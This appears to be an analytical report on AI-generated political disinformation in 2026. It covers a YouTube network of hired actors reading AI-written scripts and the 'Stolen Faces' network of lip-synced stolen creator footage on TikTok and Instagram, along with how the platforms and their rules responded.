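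Tani thought a small company with that many popular videos could make tens or even hundreds of thousands of dollars a month. If the 45 million views came over five months, YouTube would have had to pay about $11 per thousand views for the company to average $100,000 a month, so the lower end of Tani's range seems a safer estimate.

Most of the scripts dealt with real events, and the worst falsehoods were often in the titles. The title of one William video claimed that Mayor Zohran Mamdani was panicking over hotel closures, but the script claimed the opposite. YouTube has a rule against misleading titles, yet it again cited spam when it terminated the channels.

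Before the investigation, people close to Governor Gavin Newsom had privately wondered whether a foreign power was behind such videos, and Riddance had suspected a political group. Both guesses were reasonable given the videos' content, but a Casgains dashboard that anyone could find with a Google search provided better evidence. Two of the channels it tracked were called Omar Talks Canada and Julian Talks Canada, so the business apparently extended beyond American politics. The Canadian Press had earlier identified three other channels with misleading videos for Canadians, in which real people read scripts full of errors.

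When Semafor checked the channels after YouTube's terminations, some showed a notice from YouTube, while others looked as if their owners had deleted or emptied them. The network had also drawn millions of views on TikTok and other services. Clips from New York Reports, a channel Chan says he had nothing to do with, stayed on TikTok after YouTube removed the channel in August. Neither of Semafor's articles on the ghost creators includes a reply from TikTok.

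### How the "Stolen Faces" network worked

Ashley Hetherington, an American content creator, posted a four-minute TikTok video on June 17 about dating as a Christian woman. On October 25 she seemed to appear on an Instagram account called Raven, talking about Canadian job losses, American tariffs and Alberta's referendum. Raven's operator had looped the first 21 seconds of her TikTok video forwards and backwards for 200 seconds. An AI voice read a new script, and AI software redrew her lips to match.

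*Stolen Faces* (Steel et al., 2026), a report from McGill's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, compared the two videos frame by frame. On a scale where 1 means identical pixels, the median match was 0.90 for her hair and 0.84 for her eyes, but only 0.61 for her mouth. This is strong evidence that somebody altered the original footage instead of generating a lookalike.

The researchers then searched TikTok and Instagram for the same format, titles, captions and typing errors. They found at least 293 accounts, 257 on TikTok and 36 on Instagram. Between August 7 and November 4, these accounts posted 3,201 videos, which drew 22.1 million views. The network grew from three active accounts posting a combined two videos a day to 157 posting a combined 108, and it was still expanding when the researchers stopped collecting data.

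The videos averaged about 6,900 views each, but an invented story about a 48-hour ultimatum from Trump drew 5.1 million views, or 23 per cent of the total.

Very few of those viewers can have been followers. The TikTok accounts had 16,055 followers registered in Canada and 14,467 in the United States. Together these made up most of their following, so the total was below about 61,000, or fewer than 240 followers per account, while the TikTok videos had about 18 million views. TikTok's recommendations almost certainly supplied most of the audience. TikTok could have cut off most of the accounts' reach without deleting anything by making them ineligible for recommendation.

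The network targeted Canadians, not voters in the US midterms. Canada was the subject of 84 per cent of the videos, and videos about the trade war drew 71 per cent of the views. Serapio (2026) reports in *AI deepfakes use Canadian influencers’ faces to spread political disinformation* that the network also posted about the midterms and about elections in British Columbia and Quebec. Only about 510 videos weren't about Canada, and some of those may not have been about the midterms either. It would be a mistake to add these 293 accounts to the 304 that the New York Times found in the spring.

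### Where the operators were and what they wanted

The researchers concluded that the operators were almost certainly outside North America. The operators registered accounts and posted videos at times that didn't fit North American time zones, and their activity dropped when it was night in East and Southeast Asia. Some accounts had Chinese-language settings or were registered in China, and Instagram listed Raven as based there.

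The timing is stronger evidence than the Chinese settings because it draws on thousands of posts, while people buy and sell accounts across borders. An operator in Toronto could schedule videos to imitate an Asian working day, but would also have had to register accounts during those hours. Steel's team therefore treated China as its only lead on the operators' country rather than a finding.

The same research centre had found 20 YouTube channels in April that pushed secession to Albertans, and 340 Facebook pages in June that earned money from AI-written fake news. In the new case, the operators' motive is harder to explain than Chan's because the accounts had no visible way to make money. That is the best argument for a political aim, but the network was less than three months old and had posted only about 11 videos per account, so the operators may still have been building an audience to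 sell to, or accounts to sell.

The researchers said they did not know what the network was for, and the scripts don't make its purpose clear. One account used a single clip of the creator Andrei Jikh for six videos in a week. In one he says that Canada's economy is collapsing, and in another that Canada is building a future beyond the United States. Whoever ran the account could have posted both to test which story drew more viewers, or only to make Canadians quarrel.

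Mohit Rajhans, a media and technology expert, told Serapio that people can make such videos "out of pure boredom". Boredom is a poor explanation for 157 accounts that together posted more than 100 videos a day, though it might explain a single account.

### How TikTok and Meta responded

All 293 accounts were still active on November 11, the day before the report came out. None of their videos disclosed the use of AI. TikTok had put its AI label on only 4 per cent of the videos made from real creators' footage, compared with about a third in Indicator's March test. The difference may have to do with how the videos were made, because only the voice and lower face came from AI, while Indicator had used files made entirely with well-known generators.

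The shared captions should have been easier to catch. TikTok had announced in July, a month before this network started, that it was testing better ways to detect accounts devoted to AI-generated political spam. Either the test did not cover these accounts or it missed them for three months.

On November 13, soon after the research became public, TikTok said it had taken down accounts associated with the network, according to CTV News' *TikTok says it has taken down deepfake videos spreading trade falsehoods* (2026).

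Meta does not appear to have commented on the 36 Instagram accounts. They were a small part of the network but drew about four million views, or 110,000 per account, compared with about 70,000 per account on TikTok. If Meta left them up, the operators kept the accounts that drew more views on average.

A week later, TikTok launched a tool worldwide that lets politicians and accounts with many followers find and report AI content that uses their image without consent. CP24's *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally* (2026) links the launch to upcoming elections in Italy, France and Greece, not to the Canadian case.

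The tool could still help creators like Hetherington, if they have enough followers to qualify. Cole Bennett, a political commentator from Alberta, learned that someone had put an AI voice over his videos only because his followers sent him copies. A search for his face would be more reliable than waiting for followers to send them. TikTok could also use the captions on one matching video to find the rest of a network, as the researchers did with Raven's video.

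### Which rules cover a stolen face or a hired actor

Several rules could apply to each case, but the two cases have little in common apart from spam.

| Rule | Stolen faces on TikTok and Instagram | Hired actors on YouTube |
|---|---|---|
| AI label on a post | Both services required a label, since AI supplied the voices and altered the mouths. | YouTube required no label for real people who read AI-written scripts. |
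| Impersonation | The accounts used real people's faces, though Raven did not use Hetherington's name. | The actors showed their own faces and played people who did not exist. |
| Spam | The accounts shared titles, captions and typing errors. | YouTube applied this rule and terminated 20 channels. |
| Covert influence | The coordination is clear, but the aim is unknown. | Tani found a commercial motive. |
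| Paid politics | Nobody has established whether anyone paid for the videos. | One actor called the videos "paid ads", but Chan denied having political clients. |

Instagram's "AI-generated profile" label is a poor fit for Raven, whose face was stolen from a real person, Hetherington. One reviewer could argue that Raven is a new character with an AI-generated voice and mouth. Another could argue that the eyes, hair and hands are Hetherington's and that most of the picture is unaltered. Both readings are reasonable, and Instagram's published examples of AI edits that don't need the label concern people who alter their own pictures.

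The label would be a bad remedy even if it applied, because it can't repair the main wrong, which is the lack of consent. Viewers would conclude that the woman on the screen did not exist, and Hetherington would keep appearing in videos she had never agreed to make.

Rules on impersonation fit this case better. Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation, found TikTok accounts with deepfakes of real doctors and cited TikTok's ban on content that can "harmfully mislead or impersonate others". The false name complicates this slightly, because only viewers who know Hetherington may think she has taken up Canadian politics. Everyone else sees a stranger called Raven, which TikTok's separate ban on posing as a fake person covers.

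Meta's Oversight Board had already shown that a label may not be enough when a deepfake uses a real person's face. On September 17 it ordered Meta to remove a deepfake of a Scottish Labour councillor, a case it had taken up in May, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Oversight Board Orders Facebook Deepfakes Removed, Calls Meta's Safeguards Inadequate* (2026). The councillor had reported the video herself, but Meta's systems never gave her report enough priority for a person to review it. In the Haifa case, the Board had asked only for a label. The councillor's video falsely showed her making an inflammatory remark about refugees and rape, so the decision doesn't mean that Meta must remove every post that uses a stolen face, but it gives Meta little excuse for assuming that a label is enough.

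Meta could act against covert influence more easily than TikTok could, because Meta's rule would not require it to work out why the operators wanted Canadians to argue about tariffs.

The Next Web's *A political video network hired real actors to read its AI scripts* overstates the technical problem by claiming that the actors' real faces were enough to defeat every detector the platforms have built for synthetic media. Software that detects AI-written text rated the descriptions of one William video "100%" AI-generated. YouTube could run similar checks, but under its rules the results would not have led to a label.

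A notice that AI had written the scripts would also not have revealed most of the deception. Viewers took William for an independent commentator, and his channel's biography claimed he was married to the host of Victoria Foster, another channel in the network. Viewers would have learned more from a notice that one company ran both channels and paid the man on screen.

TikTok's ban on paid political promotion might cover the actors' clips, though TikTok presumably aimed it at campaigns and other sponsors. If the ban applied to anyone a publisher pays to talk about politics, it would also cover ordinary news presenters. Whether it covers the clips therefore depends largely on whether Chan told the truth about having no political clients.

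### Evidence about the midterms themselves

Neither investigation measured how many AI avatar accounts were active in the last weeks before the vote. Tani finished two months too early. The McGill researchers collected videos until the day after the election, but they tracked altered footage of real people, aimed mostly at Canadians. A useful comparison with the spring would require repeating the Times's search for October and checking how many of the 304 accounts had survived or returned. The platforms could also report how many political avatar accounts they removed during the campaign.

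Foreign content farms were still operating after the election. Lead Stories' *Good Morning Vietspam* (2026) reported on November 24 that a Belgian and Dutch investigation had found more than 750 Facebook pages spamming Belgians with AI-generated stories, and compared them to Vietnamese pages aimed at Americans. These pages published stories under a page's name rather than an invented influencer's, so they don't show whether the AI-generated influencers had lasted.

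Semafor's findings describe the ghost creators' audience, but the view counts and comments can't establish whether the videos changed anyone's opinions, made them angrier or made them more likely to vote. Mason Broxham of Riddance thought the commenters were probably real, since the alternative was a fake commenting operation too sophisticated for his team to detect. The videos drew 90,000 comments on 45 million views, or about one comment for every 500 views. The dashboard showed that most of Victoria Foster's viewers were over 65 and that three other channels had almost the same audience.

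A platform could measure how these videos affect users by showing fewer of them to a randomly chosen group and surveying that group and a comparison group before and after the election. Outside researchers can run a smaller version of this experiment with volunteers, but only the platforms can vary what millions of people see in their ordinary feeds.
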